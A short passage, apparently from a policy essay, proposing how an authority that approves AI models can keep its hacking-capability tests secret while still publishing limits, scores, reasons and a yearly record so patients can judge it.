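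Some secrecy is necessary, but the authority can publish the limit, the score and its reasons without publishing the hacking tasks. It can let someone with security clearance read the full file and argue on the patients' behalf. In an emergency, it can restrict a model first and explain within days, since a restriction is easier to undo than a release. It can also publish a yearly list of the models it approved and anything that went wrong with them, so patients can judge its record without seeing the tests.
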